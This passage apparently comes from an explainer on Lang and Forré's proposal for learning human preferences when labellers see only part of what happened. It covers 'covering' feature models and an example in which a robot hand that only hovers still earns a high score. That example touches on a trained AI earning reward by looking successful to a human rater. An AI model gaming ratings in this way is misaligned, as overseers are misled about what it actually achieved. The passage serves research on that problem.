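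Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can list all the features a person uses, let alone specify that person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a less exact model is enough if it leaves no ambiguity of its own and "covers" the true model, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and scores the true model allows. This works if a linear calculation can convert the developer's features into the labeller's in a way that fits the labeller's beliefs. They suggest getting such features from the internal representations of large pretrained models, but the proposal is preliminary and they report no experiments.

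A wrong model of what the labeller believed could also make the problem worse. If the developer thinks the labeller noticed that the hand was only hovering, the 10 points will count as evidence that people like hovering. The developer may not be able to detect the error from the scores alone, because they are equally consistent with people valuing hovering highly.
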